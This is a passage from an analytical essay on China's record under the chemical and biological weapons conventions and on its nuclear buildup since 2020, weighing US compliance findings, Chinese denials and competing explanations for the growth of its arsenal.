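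Most of the work since then has involved civilian industry. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), 17 government bodies coordinate policy, and an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles daily business. Provinces have their own offices, as do cities and counties with large chemical industries. Companies need permits to build plants for controlled chemicals and to make, import or export them. Since 2001 the criminal code has punished the illegal manufacture, transport and storage of toxic substances.

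China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough to qualify for inspection, about 28 percent of the world total. By April 2023 China had hosted 475 industry inspections, more than any other country, and another 146 inspections at sites with abandoned Japanese weapons. Shen Bo, China's ambassador to the OPCW, later put the number of industry inspections at more than 540 and said that none had left an unresolved issue (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, 2026).

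Still, inspectors seldom visit the average plant. The *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation* to the OPCW (2025) reports 33 industry inspections in each of three consecutive years. At that rate, visiting all 1,390 sites once would take about 42 years, although inspectors go more often to plants that handle the more dangerous chemicals. China wants to reform the system without adding to the burden on industry, and to improve the geographical balance of inspections. Any country that hosts more inspections than the others would have an interest in both changes.

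The OPCW also has some access to the Chinese military. China's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals belongs to the army's Institute of Chemical Defence, which OPCW staff visited in 2019. The institute's laboratory and another at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences both earned the top grade when the OPCW (2025) tested how well laboratories detect chemical agents in biomedical samples. The test measures technical skill and does not cover a laboratory's other work. The United States had sanctioned the academy in 2021 over what it called "brain-control weaponry".

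### The weapons Japan left behind

China has a reason to support the convention that no other nuclear power shares. Japanese troops used poison gas in China during the Second World War and buried or dumped much of their remaining stock there in 1945. A Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman quoted in *China again urges Japan to destroy the abandoned chemical weapons* (Zhao, 2025) said these weapons have since poisoned more than 2,000 people. Under the convention, a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another member's territory after 1925 must pay for their destruction and provide the equipment and experts, and the host country must cooperate.

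China once estimated the total at two million weapons, and Japan at about 700,000. The OPCW (2017) reported that searchers had found about 56,000 items across China and that Japan had destroyed 46,000 of them. It estimated that another 330,000 were buried at Haerbaling, in the northeastern province of Jilin.

Japan was supposed to finish destroying its abandoned chemical weapons in China by 2007. The Executive Council approved new plans that ran to 2012, 2016, 2022 and 2027, and China counts four missed deadlines. The third extension left Japan some room, as the Japanese Foreign Ministry describes it as a plan to finish "preferably within the year 2022". The pandemic stopped work for a time. Destruction sped up after Japan opened new chambers at Haerbaling in October 2022. According to the Government of Japan (2023), they have 12 times the capacity of the earlier chamber of that type.

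By March 2023 Japan had destroyed 65,903 items, and by July 2024 it had destroyed nearly 100,000 of the roughly 130,000 recovered, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) reported. That is a pace of about 25,000 a year. If the OPCW's 2017 estimate is right, some 286,000 items remained in mid-2024, which would take another 11 years to destroy at that pace. Japan is therefore very unlikely to finish in 2027.

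China blames the slow pace of destruction on a lack of will in Tokyo. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports a Chinese complaint that Japan cut the project's budget by 22 percent in 2026 while Japanese defense spending rose. But the work is also slow because it is dangerous and because nobody knows where all the weapons are. In May 2026, shells ruptured during disposal and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, according to a news report reprinted by IDSA (2026), an Indian research institute.

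China contributes a good deal to the cleanup. It agreed to let Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese soil, and in 2023 it was storing 32,300 of them awaiting destruction. It also uses the delays politically. In March 2026 Shen Bo raised the missed deadlines, then turned to the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan and warned of revived militarism. That November, China held an event on the abandoned weapons at the OPCW's annual conference, and more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended.

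### The *Yinhe*

In July 1993, six months after China signed the convention, American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both can be used to make mustard gas. China denied it. The US Navy followed the ship, Gulf ports turned it away under American pressure, and it waited at sea for about three weeks. China then agreed to let Saudi and Chinese officials search the cargo with American experts at Dammam, Saudi Arabia. By 4 September they had found neither chemical. The United States said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence and did not apologize.

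Chinese officials still cite the *Yinhe* as proof that American intelligence is unreliable, sometimes together with the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The incident helps explain why China distrusted foreign intelligence in the test ban talks, since Sha Zukang, its chief negotiator in those talks, had led the Chinese side at Dammam.

The same facts could support a different conclusion, since an inspection cleared China. The search also showed only what was on one ship. In May 1997, a month after China ratified the convention, the United States imposed sanctions on several Chinese companies and individuals for allegedly helping Iran's chemical weapons program.

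### American concerns about drugs and toxins

The United States is currently concerned about military research on *pharmaceutical-based agents*, drugs such as fentanyl that can knock people out or kill them when sprayed into the air. Russian forces used fentanyl derivatives to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theater in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died.

The U.S. State Department's separate report to Congress on chemical weapons, the *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), says that the United States "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations, a finding the department first made in 2021. The report gives two reasons: scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military uses of certain drugs, and other Chinese organizations were doing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. The 2025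 edition, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), adds that the Chinese military had expressed interest in funding the development and production of these agents for "a range of operational applications".

The newspaper wrote that China "appears to be violating" the convention, which is stronger than the U.S. State Department's language in 2024. That year the department certified Russia, Iran, Syria and Burma as non-compliant, but not China. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the department's general report on all arms treaties, uses the term "compliance concern" when the facts or the law are too uncertain to find a violation. The public evidence against China consists of expressions of interest and of research that could have a defensive purpose. The convention allows research on protection against toxic chemicals, and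 an army that expects to treat victims of an agent has to study that agent.

China has answered only part of the accusation. In November 2023 its officials told the United States that China does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, but that statement does not cover the work of its military laboratories. China also opposed a 2021 decision by the convention's members that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement, a purpose for which the convention allows toxic chemicals. With Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the convention lets each country choose its own policing methods as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit that purpose. That interpretation would give a government a legal reason to keep such drugs.

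Talks have not settled the matter. An American official told The Washington Times (2024) that China had put off regular consultations on chemical and biological weapons since 2020, though the two governments discussed the subject in November 2023. The United States could request a challenge inspection, but in most cases the State Department prefers to try diplomacy first. Inspectors might not learn much, because a laboratory can easily hide small amounts of a drug and the same experiment can serve defense or attack.

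### What the convention has cost China

Banning the weapons themselves required little of China. A country with nuclear weapons has less use for poison gas, and Zhang Wenjin had asked for such a treaty in 1980. Staying out would have hurt China's growing chemical industry, because from 2000 members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. China would also have lost its legal claim on Japan. A government that cared only about its interests would probably have joined.

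The inspections are a larger concession. China opened more than a thousand plants and a military institute to foreign inspectors, and it accepted that a search could take place anywhere in the country. It has kept to these terms while its chemical industry became the largest in the world, which is some evidence for an internalized norm by the test of growing strength. Its permits, criminal penalties and local offices also seem to be more than a show for foreigners. But commercial interest could explain much of this, since exporters benefit from a clean record. Bureaucratic habit could too. Officials who have hosted inspections for more than 25 years may see them as a normal part of the job without believing that outsiders have a right to check on China. China's position on nuclear inspections in 1996 suggests that its acceptance of inspectors in one field did not extend to another.

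The way China presents its record fits a concern for status. It announces its inspection totals at OPCW meetings, and in 2025 it hosted the organization's first workshop on artificial intelligence and chemical safety. China is also the second-largest contributor to the OPCW's budget. According to a letter from experts reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), the United States, the largest contributor, had not paid the $17 million it owed for 2026. The OPCW's financial advisers had warned that the organization might have to cancel inspections.

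China does worst on the test of how a state reacts when others break the rule. As Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. In 2018 China and 23 other members voted against the decision to have the OPCW identify those responsible, and China then voted against the organization's budget for five years because it paid for that work. In May 2026, after Assad's fall, OPCW experts confirmed the discovery of dozens of his government's chemical weapons. China's stated objection is that the convention gives the OPCW no authority to assign blame, and a government could hold that legal view sincerely. But in practice China's opposition protected Syria and its ally Russia from scrutiny, while China was asking the OPCW to monitor Japan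 more closely.

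## The Biological Weapons Convention

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no inspectors. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but only in quantities that the testing justifies. Members must also destroy any biological weapons they already have or convert them to peaceful use.

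The governments that wrote the treaty deliberately left out inspections. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) cites an official paper recording that the treaty would rest on "national rather than on international means of verification". Biological facilities are also hard to inspect. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare the quantities that go in with those that come out, but *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) explains that this method works poorly for living organisms because they multiply and die. A government can therefore expect to hide violations for much longer than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union hid a large program for years.

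### What China has declared

China joined the convention on 15 November 1984. In a statement deposited at the time, the government noted that China had been a victim of biological weapons, which Japanese forces used there during the Second World War. It declared that China had never produced or possessed such weapons and never would. It also criticized the convention for lacking verification and penalties.

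Since 1987 members have exchanged yearly reports, called *confidence-building measures*, on subjects such as disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and biodefense research. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has filed one every year since 1989. The U.S. State Department counted just over 110 reports in 2024, when the treaty had 186 members. Nobody checks the reports, and they were never meant to show whether a country is complying. Members are also expected to report any past offensive program, and China has reported none.

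Chinese law has become stricter over the same period. The criminal penalties introduced in 2001 for toxic substances also cover pathogens, and export controls on biological equipment followed in 2002. The biosecurity law, in force since 15 April 2021, prohibits developing, making, acquiring or possessing biological weapons. These laws help keep pathogens away from terrorists and careless companies, which China would want under any reading of its motives. They are weak evidence about the army, because a government with a secret weapons program would not prosecute its own scientists for working on it.

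China also proposed a code of conduct for scientists to the treaty's members in 2016 and hosted a seminar on a draft in Tianjin in 2018. In July 2021 Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of voluntary principles for responsible research. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, endorsed them, and the World Health Organization included them in its own guidance.

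China cares about getting credit for the guidelines. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed in August 2026 to delete a reference to them from a draft report by the treaty's members. Iran suggested that members merely "take note" of them. China replied that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Concern for status explains China's position well, since the guidelines bring it recognition and oblige its government to do very little.

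The scientists and policy experts involved may be more committed than that. The *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), by an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association, reports "significant agreement" between experts from the two countries about biological risks. Johnston thought persuasion could work through this sort of contact. However, the statement prioritizes stopping misuse by non-state actors, and the two governments can cooperate on that without opening military laboratories to each other.

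### The American findings

The U.S. State Department's 2025 compliance report found that China "previously engaged in activities with potential [biological weapons] applications", including toxin research, which raised concerns about its compliance with the treaty's basic ban. It also found that the United States lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated the older weapons program that American officials believe it had. The department did not find that China is violating the treaty, but it accused Russia and North Korea of doing so by running offensive programs. It does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the report by early December 2026.

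American concerns about China go back to at least 1993, but in 2018 the department assessed only Russia under this treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) shows that the department covered China again in 2019. The Washington Times (2022) quotes the 2022 edition of the department's report, and a later article in the same newspaper quotes the 2024 edition.

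| Edition | Recent research | Past program |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | China "engaged during the reporting period" in activities with possible dual uses | Not enough information to tell whether China eliminated it |
| 2022 | China "continued to engage" in such activities | Offensive work lasted until 1987, and China did not fully disclose it |
| 2024 | Activities with potential weapons applications, including "possible development of toxins for military purposes" | Not covered in the newspaper's account |
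| 2025 | China "previously engaged" in such activities, including toxin "research" | Lasted from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s; still not enough information |

*Dual-use* research can serve medicine or defense as well as weapons. The wording grew more pointed up to 2024, when the department referred to weapons applications and mentioned marine toxins for the first time. The 2025 wording is milder, with "previously" in place of "continued" and "research" in place of "possible development". But the change may mean little, because later in the same report the department says that Chinese military medical institutions did such work in 2024. The department also notes that the report covers events under the previous American administration, which could explain "previously".

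### Evidence about the past program

The department makes specific claims about the past program but has published no proof of them. It writes that China reportedly weaponized ricin, botulinum toxins and the bacteria that cause anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. It places two production facilities in Beijing and Lingbao.

The department places that production before China signed the treaty in 1972, but it was Taiwan's government that signed in China's name that year, and Beijing later declared the signature void. Production before 1972 would therefore not have violated the treaty, although it would make China's 1984 statement false. The claim that the program lasted until 1987 or later is more serious, because China would then have been violating the treaty during its first years as a member. The department identifies no site, document or witness for those years.

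The best-known account from outside the American government is second-hand and comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program who moved to the United States in 1992. He later wrote that two outbreaks of hemorrhagic fever had struck northwestern China in the late 1980s, and that Soviet analysts blamed an accident at a weapons laboratory near Lop Nur. Lop Nur is far from both places the State Department names, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other.

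### Evidence about present research

Outsiders can confirm more about China's current research, but that research is less incriminating. The State Department writes that Chinese institutions identify, test and characterize potent marine toxins, and that China leaves this work out of its yearly reports. Scientists also study such toxins to develop painkillers, treat poisoning and keep seafood safe. The omission would matter more if the work were part of a military biodefense program, which members of the convention are expected to describe.

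The department adds that China could probably use public artificial intelligence tools to advance weapons-related work, but many countries have the same capability. The public case therefore rests on military institutions doing research with more than one possible purpose. An outsider could not tell whether this work broke the treaty without knowing the quantities produced or seeing plans for delivering the toxins.

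### China's denials and counter-charges

Chinese officials reject the American reports as a whole. After the 2020 edition appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused the United States of "fabricating" issues and "posturing as a judge or referee", according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World's Deadliest Weapons*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized that edition for offering little evidence, though the criticism covered the whole report and not biology in particular.

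The consultations that China has put off since 2020 covered biological issues in 2017 and 2018. According to The Washington Times (2021), they lapsed when Chinese officials missed a video meeting and cited technical problems. A government with something to hide would behave this way, but an innocent one might too if it saw no point in helping a rival build a case against it.

China's counter-charges concern American laboratories. China Daily's *US urged to obey weapons convention* (2021) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, urged the United States in September 2021 to meet its obligations transparently. Chinese officials also called for an outside investigation of Fort Detrick, the US Army's main biodefense center. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Zhao claimed that the United States controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. American officials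 replied that they had helped foreign public health laboratories store pathogens safely and detect outbreaks.

That November, Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate its allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting in favor, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained. China has not publicly pressed Russia in the same way about Russia's own program, and in October 2021 the two countries' foreign ministers issued a joint statement on strengthening the treaty. As with Syria's chemical weapons, China treats accusations against its rivals and its partners differently. It may not believe what Washington says about Russia, but it accepted Russian claims about Ukraine that most of the council would not support.

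### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments have tried once to add verification to the treaty. In 1993, a group of experts identified 21 possible measures, some on site and others from a distance. Members then began negotiating a *protocol*, a legally binding addition to the treaty that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. China took part in the detailed work, and in July 1998 it submitted a nine-page paper, *Declaration formats* (1998), on what countries should disclose about their biodefense programs.

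In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that its measures would not detect cheating and would expose biodefense work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and China has said ever since that it regrets this. It has repeatedly called for new talks and helped to pay for UN research on verification, including Revill (2023), *Verifying the BWC*. In an October 2024 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called a verification mechanism "the most effective means to address compliance concerns".

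It is hard to know how much weight to give China's support for a verification protocol. China has at least been consistent, since it complained about the lack of verification when it joined the convention, long before the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. But China has never had to open its laboratories under a protocol, and since 2001 it has been able to rely on American opposition to block one. When a deal was close in the test ban talks, Chinese negotiators worked to make inspections harder to start.

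### The working group since 2022

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, with a mandate that includes verification and possible legally binding measures. China submitted a paper on verification in 2023. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In December 2024 Russia blocked a plan for a special conference that would have created two bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation. A session in December 2025 ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), and another in February 2026 made only modest progress.

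The session of August 2026 went somewhat better. Delegates ended it having agreed, formally or in informal talks, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, including almost all of the paragraphs on what discussions of verification might cover. Even if members adopt the whole text, it will start another round of talks, in a new group open to all members, rather than create inspections. The working group's last scheduled session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

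China has not been the main obstacle. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions. The American position has been mixed. In September 2025 President Trump announced an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) treats the announcement as a political opening. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told senators that he wanted such a system in the very near term. Yet in August 2026 American delegates questioned the draft's references to legally binding verification. China will face a real test only if Washington agrees to a binding system that would send inspectors to both countries' military laboratories.

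A narrower form of checking has existed since 1987, when the UN Secretary-General gained the power to send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. China has nominated experts and laboratories for this work and led tests of laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024. In October 2026 it joined Russia, Iran and 15 other countries in asking for a review of the rules, which date from 1990 (闫, 2026, *中俄等18国发表联合声明*). The review could update outdated methods or give accused governments more ways to delay an investigation.

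### One treaty with inspectors and one without

China has joined both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most people find the two kinds of weapon similarly repugnant, but only the chemical convention provides for inspectors, and biological violations take far longer to detect. If China cheated only on the biological ban, that would suggest that its officials care more about detection than about the norm against these weapons.

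| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| China joined | 1997 | 1984 |
| Outside checks | Regular inspections | None; China reports on itself each year |
| Past program | China declared former production facilities | China says it never had one; the United States disagrees |
| Current American complaint | Military interest in drugs and toxins | Military research on toxins and biotechnology |

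China's records under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention differ most in what it has declared about the past. China declared former chemical weapons facilities when it knew that inspectors were coming, but it has declared no former biological weapons facilities. If the United States is right that China also had a biological weapons program, then China admitted the program that was risky to hide and denied the one that it could hide safely. That would be evidence that China has not internalized a norm of openness. It would not show that China still wants biological weapons, because a government may hide an abandoned program to avoid embarrassment.

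Even then, inspection would not be the only possible explanation. China made its biological declaration 13 years before its chemical one, when its diplomats had far less experience of arms control. Admitting to a biological program later would also have meant admitting that the 1984 statement was false. And the Chemical Weapons Convention legally requires states to declare past production facilities, while reporting a past biological program is only a political commitment.

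The comparison is weaker for present conduct because the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention overlap. Both cover toxins, and American officials cite Chinese research on marine toxins under both. Chemical inspectors mostly visit declared industrial plants, so they would be unlikely to learn much about a small military toxin project. On toxins, China therefore faces little more outside scrutiny under the chemical treaty than under the biological one, which has no inspections.

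The lack of inspectors also makes a clean record weaker evidence of compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden program has a 2 percent chance of exposure each year without inspections. It would have about a 43 percent chance of staying hidden for the 42 years since 1984. An analyst who began with even odds that China had such a program would still put the probability at about 30 percent after those 42 years without proof. If inspections raised the yearly chance of exposure to 20 percent, the analyst would reach a similar figure after only about four years without proof.

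The available evidence doesn't support a firm verdict on China's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention. The most damaging claims come from a single rival government that has kept its sources secret, and China lets nobody check its denials. Archives or witnesses from Beijing and Lingbao could still settle whether China had a weapons program in the 1980s. Its current toxin research would be harder to judge, even with full access to the laboratories, because inspectors would also have to find out what the army intended to do with the results.

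## The nuclear buildup since 2020 and the refusal of three-way limits

Commercial satellites have photographed much of China's nuclear buildup, whereas its toxin research goes on inside closed laboratories. China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019. By 2026 it had 600 to 620 warheads and some 320 new missile silos, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. No treaty caps China's arsenal, so this growth breaks no promise about numbers. But Chinese leaders had kept the force small for decades when nobody required them to, so the growth tests whether that restraint was an internalized norm.

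### How outsiders estimate the arsenal

The Chinese government has never published a count of its warheads. Outside analysts start with the missiles, submarines and bombers they can see in satellite images, parades and tests, then assume how many warheads each carries. They compare the result with official statements and estimates of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium China has produced. American researchers found the new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, but an image can't show whether a silo holds a missile or how many warheads the missile carries. 320 silos would hold 320 warheads at one per silo, or 960 at three per silo.

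Recent estimates of China's stockpile are all close to 600 warheads. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 600, with more in production. Kristensen and Korda also work on SIPRI's figures, so the two estimates are not independent. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's figure was in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024.

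Analysts disagree more about how many warheads China had when the buildup began. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated a number in the low 200s, well below the independent estimate of 290 for 2019. The arsenal has therefore tripled by the Pentagon's count and roughly doubled by the independent one. Hui Zhang, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, had once estimated about 170 warheads and saw no convincing evidence of significant growth.

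The 2030 projection is the least certain number. To reach 1,000 warheads by the end of that year, China would need to add about 76 a year from January 2026, nearly four times the 20 that SIPRI counted in 2025. The Pentagon reported that production had slowed in 2024 but did not lower its projection.

SIPRI thinks the vast majority of China's warheads are not ready to fire because China stores them apart from their launchers. It estimates that about 34 were deployed in January 2026, up from 24 a year earlier. Citing American government sources, it adds that the three silo fields hold about 100 missiles, some of which may carry warheads. Its reported total of 775 land-based silos is hard to reconcile with other counts, unless the total includes mobile launchers.

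### No first use and minimum deterrence

China's traditional nuclear policy combines a no-first-use pledge with *minimum deterrence*, which means keeping only the force needed to make an attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* uses "assured retaliation" for a similar idea, which also requires that enough weapons survive an enemy's first strike.

Both parts are older than China's work in international institutions. Hui Zhang quotes Premier Zhou Enlai saying in 1957 that the force "should not be large". Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. China made its no-first-use pledge in 1964, sixteen years before its diplomats took their seats in Geneva. China could not have learned this restraint there, although its diplomats' work may later have given officials more reasons to defend it.

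A no-first-use pledge is easy to make and impossible to verify in peacetime, but China's storage practices made its pledge more believable. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, explains that China kept its warheads at central sites for decades, and that crews would have had to collect them and fit them to missiles before firing. Mount considers this a costly signal that China meant what it said, because it slowed any launch and left the weapons easier to destroy.

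China may now be giving up part of that signal. In a second paper, Mount (2024) cites the Pentagon's view that China will probably prepare many of its new silo-based and submarine-based weapons to launch on warning, after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Launching on warning is arguably consistent with no first use if the warning is correct, but after a false alarm China would have fired first. In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office repeated the no-first-use pledge and confirmed that China was improving its early warning and "rapid response".

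China has also tried to turn its no-first-use pledge into a mutual treaty. It sent the other four recognized nuclear powers a draft in January 1994 and raised the idea again in July 2024. China would give up little under such a treaty, since it already makes the promise, while the United States would lose the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. Tong Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, writes that American strategists doubt the pledge and expect that China would threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a conventional war. Chinese analysts see American plans to limit damage from a retaliatory strike as preparation to fight and win a nuclear war.

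### Three explanations of the buildup

The first explanation is that Chinese leaders never had a norm of restraint, and kept the force small only while they were poor or felt safe. In *The Bomb is Back*, Tong Zhao (2026) presents China's nuclear restraint as a myth. According to Semafor's summary of that essay, Chinese leaders came to believe that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to shake American confidence in "overall dominance". In an earlier article for the Carnegie Endowment (2021), Zhao wrote that previous leaders held back because they had more important priorities and saw no immediate foreign threat.

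The second explanation, which Hui Zhang offers in his December 2026 article, is that China's doctrine stayed the same while its adversary changed. In 1965 the government approved four types of missile with targets ranging from the Soviet Far East to the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969, it redirected the program against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s China's leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped both enlarging the force and producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. China still had almost no ability to hit the United States, but the two countries were then close to being allies. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and set the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

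Simple arithmetic shows how the same aim could require a much larger arsenal:

warheads needed = warheads that must arrive ÷ (share that survives an attack × share that gets past defenses).

As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese leaders want 10 warheads to reach their targets. If half the force would survive an American strike and face no missile defenses, they need 20. If the strike would destroy 90 percent of the force and missile defenses would stop half of the rest, they need 200. If the defenses would stop 80 percent of the rest, they need 500.

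Chinese writing supports this account. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found that Chinese authors linked no first use to mutual vulnerability and thought a lean stockpile was enough to ensure that vulnerability. More recent authors worry about missile defenses and accurate conventional weapons. The Jamestown Foundation traces Chinese alarm about missile defense to the late 1980s and finds that it peaked in 2017, when the United States deployed a defense system in South Korea. Chinese analysts feared that the system's radar could observe their missiles releasing warheads and decoys. The white paper objects to Golden Dome, an American plan for a global missile defense. *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the plan includes interceptors in space.

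The third explanation is that under Xi, a small circle of political and military leaders decided on the buildup without the diplomats and scientists who had worked on arms control since the 1980s. According to Semafor's summary of Zhao's essay, many top officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. Zhao noted in his 2021 article that Chinese experts had long favored gradual modernization, a much smaller change than the buildup that followed.

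| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint was never a norm | Records of past leaders who wanted a larger force but could not afford it; growth that continues after China can surely retaliate | A halt once retaliation is secure, although China could afford more |
| Same doctrine, new adversary | Money spent mainly on surviving attack and getting past defenses; slower growth if the United States limits its defenses | A force built for limited nuclear war, or growth that ignores what the United States deploys |
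| Leaders sidelined the specialists | Records of specialists who objected or were left out; a return to restraint under a later leader | Records of specialists asking for the larger force |

Zhang and Zhao both attribute the timing of the buildup to Chinese leaders' growing belief in the 2010s that the United States was hostile. Money alone does not explain the timing, because China's economy grew many times over between 1990 and 2015 while its arsenal stayed small. Missile defense alone does not explain it either, because the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, more than a decade before Chinese leaders settled on the size of the new force.

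Most of the visible weapons fit Zhang's explanation. Mobile missiles and submarines are hard to find, and although silos are not, an attacker that cannot tell which of them hold missiles has to target them all. At two warheads per silo, China's 320 new silos would absorb 640 American warheads. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific, which Kristensen and colleagues describe as the first full-range test of that type. By contrast, the small warheads that the Pentagon thinks China probably wants for a regional war would be more useful for fighting than for retaliating against cities.

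Zhang's explanation is also hard to disprove. China has not said how many warheads must get through or what losses it expects, so almost any total could count as the minimum. In *Raising the minimum*, Goldstein (2022) is sympathetic to the view that China wants a secure retaliatory force, but still calls the buildup a "significant recalibration" of minimum deterrence. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Zhao (2024) asked whether a government that wants a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" still has the old limited goal. Zhang expects the final size to depend heavily on American missile defenses and on American weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles before launch. If the United States scaled these back and China kept building at the same rate, that would count strongly against his explanation.

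The third explanation is the most favorable to Johnston because it allows that the diplomats he studied changed their minds and then lost influence. But there is little evidence for it, because outsiders don't know who took part in the decision. Even in the 1990s, arms control specialists had more say over treaties than over the size of the force. If they never controlled the number of warheads, their declining influence can't explain why that number rose.

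None of the three explanations gives much support to the idea that international institutions taught China's top leaders nuclear restraint. If Zhang is right, the leaders may well have internalized a rule that nuclear weapons are only for retaliation, but they learned it from Mao and Zhou. That rule permits a large arsenal whenever leaders think retaliation requires one.

### Article VI and the missing plutonium reports

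Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion that this duty includes bringing disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. In 2020 American officials began to argue that China could not meet its Article VI obligation while it enlarged its arsenal and refused to negotiate about it.

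China says in its white paper that it has fulfilled its obligations under the treaty, and that countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. Article VI doesn't say who must cut first, but it doesn't specify a forum, a deadline or a number either. China could also point out that France and Britain, with about 290 and 225 warheads, stay out of American and Russian arms reduction talks too. That comparison is weaker than it was in 2019, when China had about as many warheads as France, because China now has roughly twice as many.

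The vague wording makes a violation hard to prove against any nuclear power, so China's conduct at the treaty's review conference in August 2022 is more revealing. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) reports that China defeated a call for a moratorium on producing nuclear material for weapons, which could have limited its buildup. China also resisted new transparency commitments, but dropped its objection on the second-to-last day so that the conference could agree on a final text, which Russia then blocked. China protected its ability to build warheads and gave way on reporting when it risked being blamed for failure, as a government concerned with status would. It also opposes the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, although it has called for their complete prohibition since 1964.

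China also stopped publicly reporting its civilian plutonium stocks during the same period. In 1997, it and eight other countries had agreed on guidelines under which each would report these stocks to the International Atomic Energy Agency every year, though the guidelines were not legally binding. China's last report, for 2016, listed 40.9 kilograms.

The missing reports matter because China has been building two fast reactors that could produce plutonium well suited to weapons, as well as plants to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Independent estimates put its older military plutonium stock at around 2.9 tonnes. At the commonly assumed four kilograms per warhead, that is enough for about 725 warheads, so an arsenal of more than 1,000 might need new plutonium. But Zhang considers the supply of nuclear material a weaker limit than many analysts assume, and China could use less plutonium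 in each warhead.

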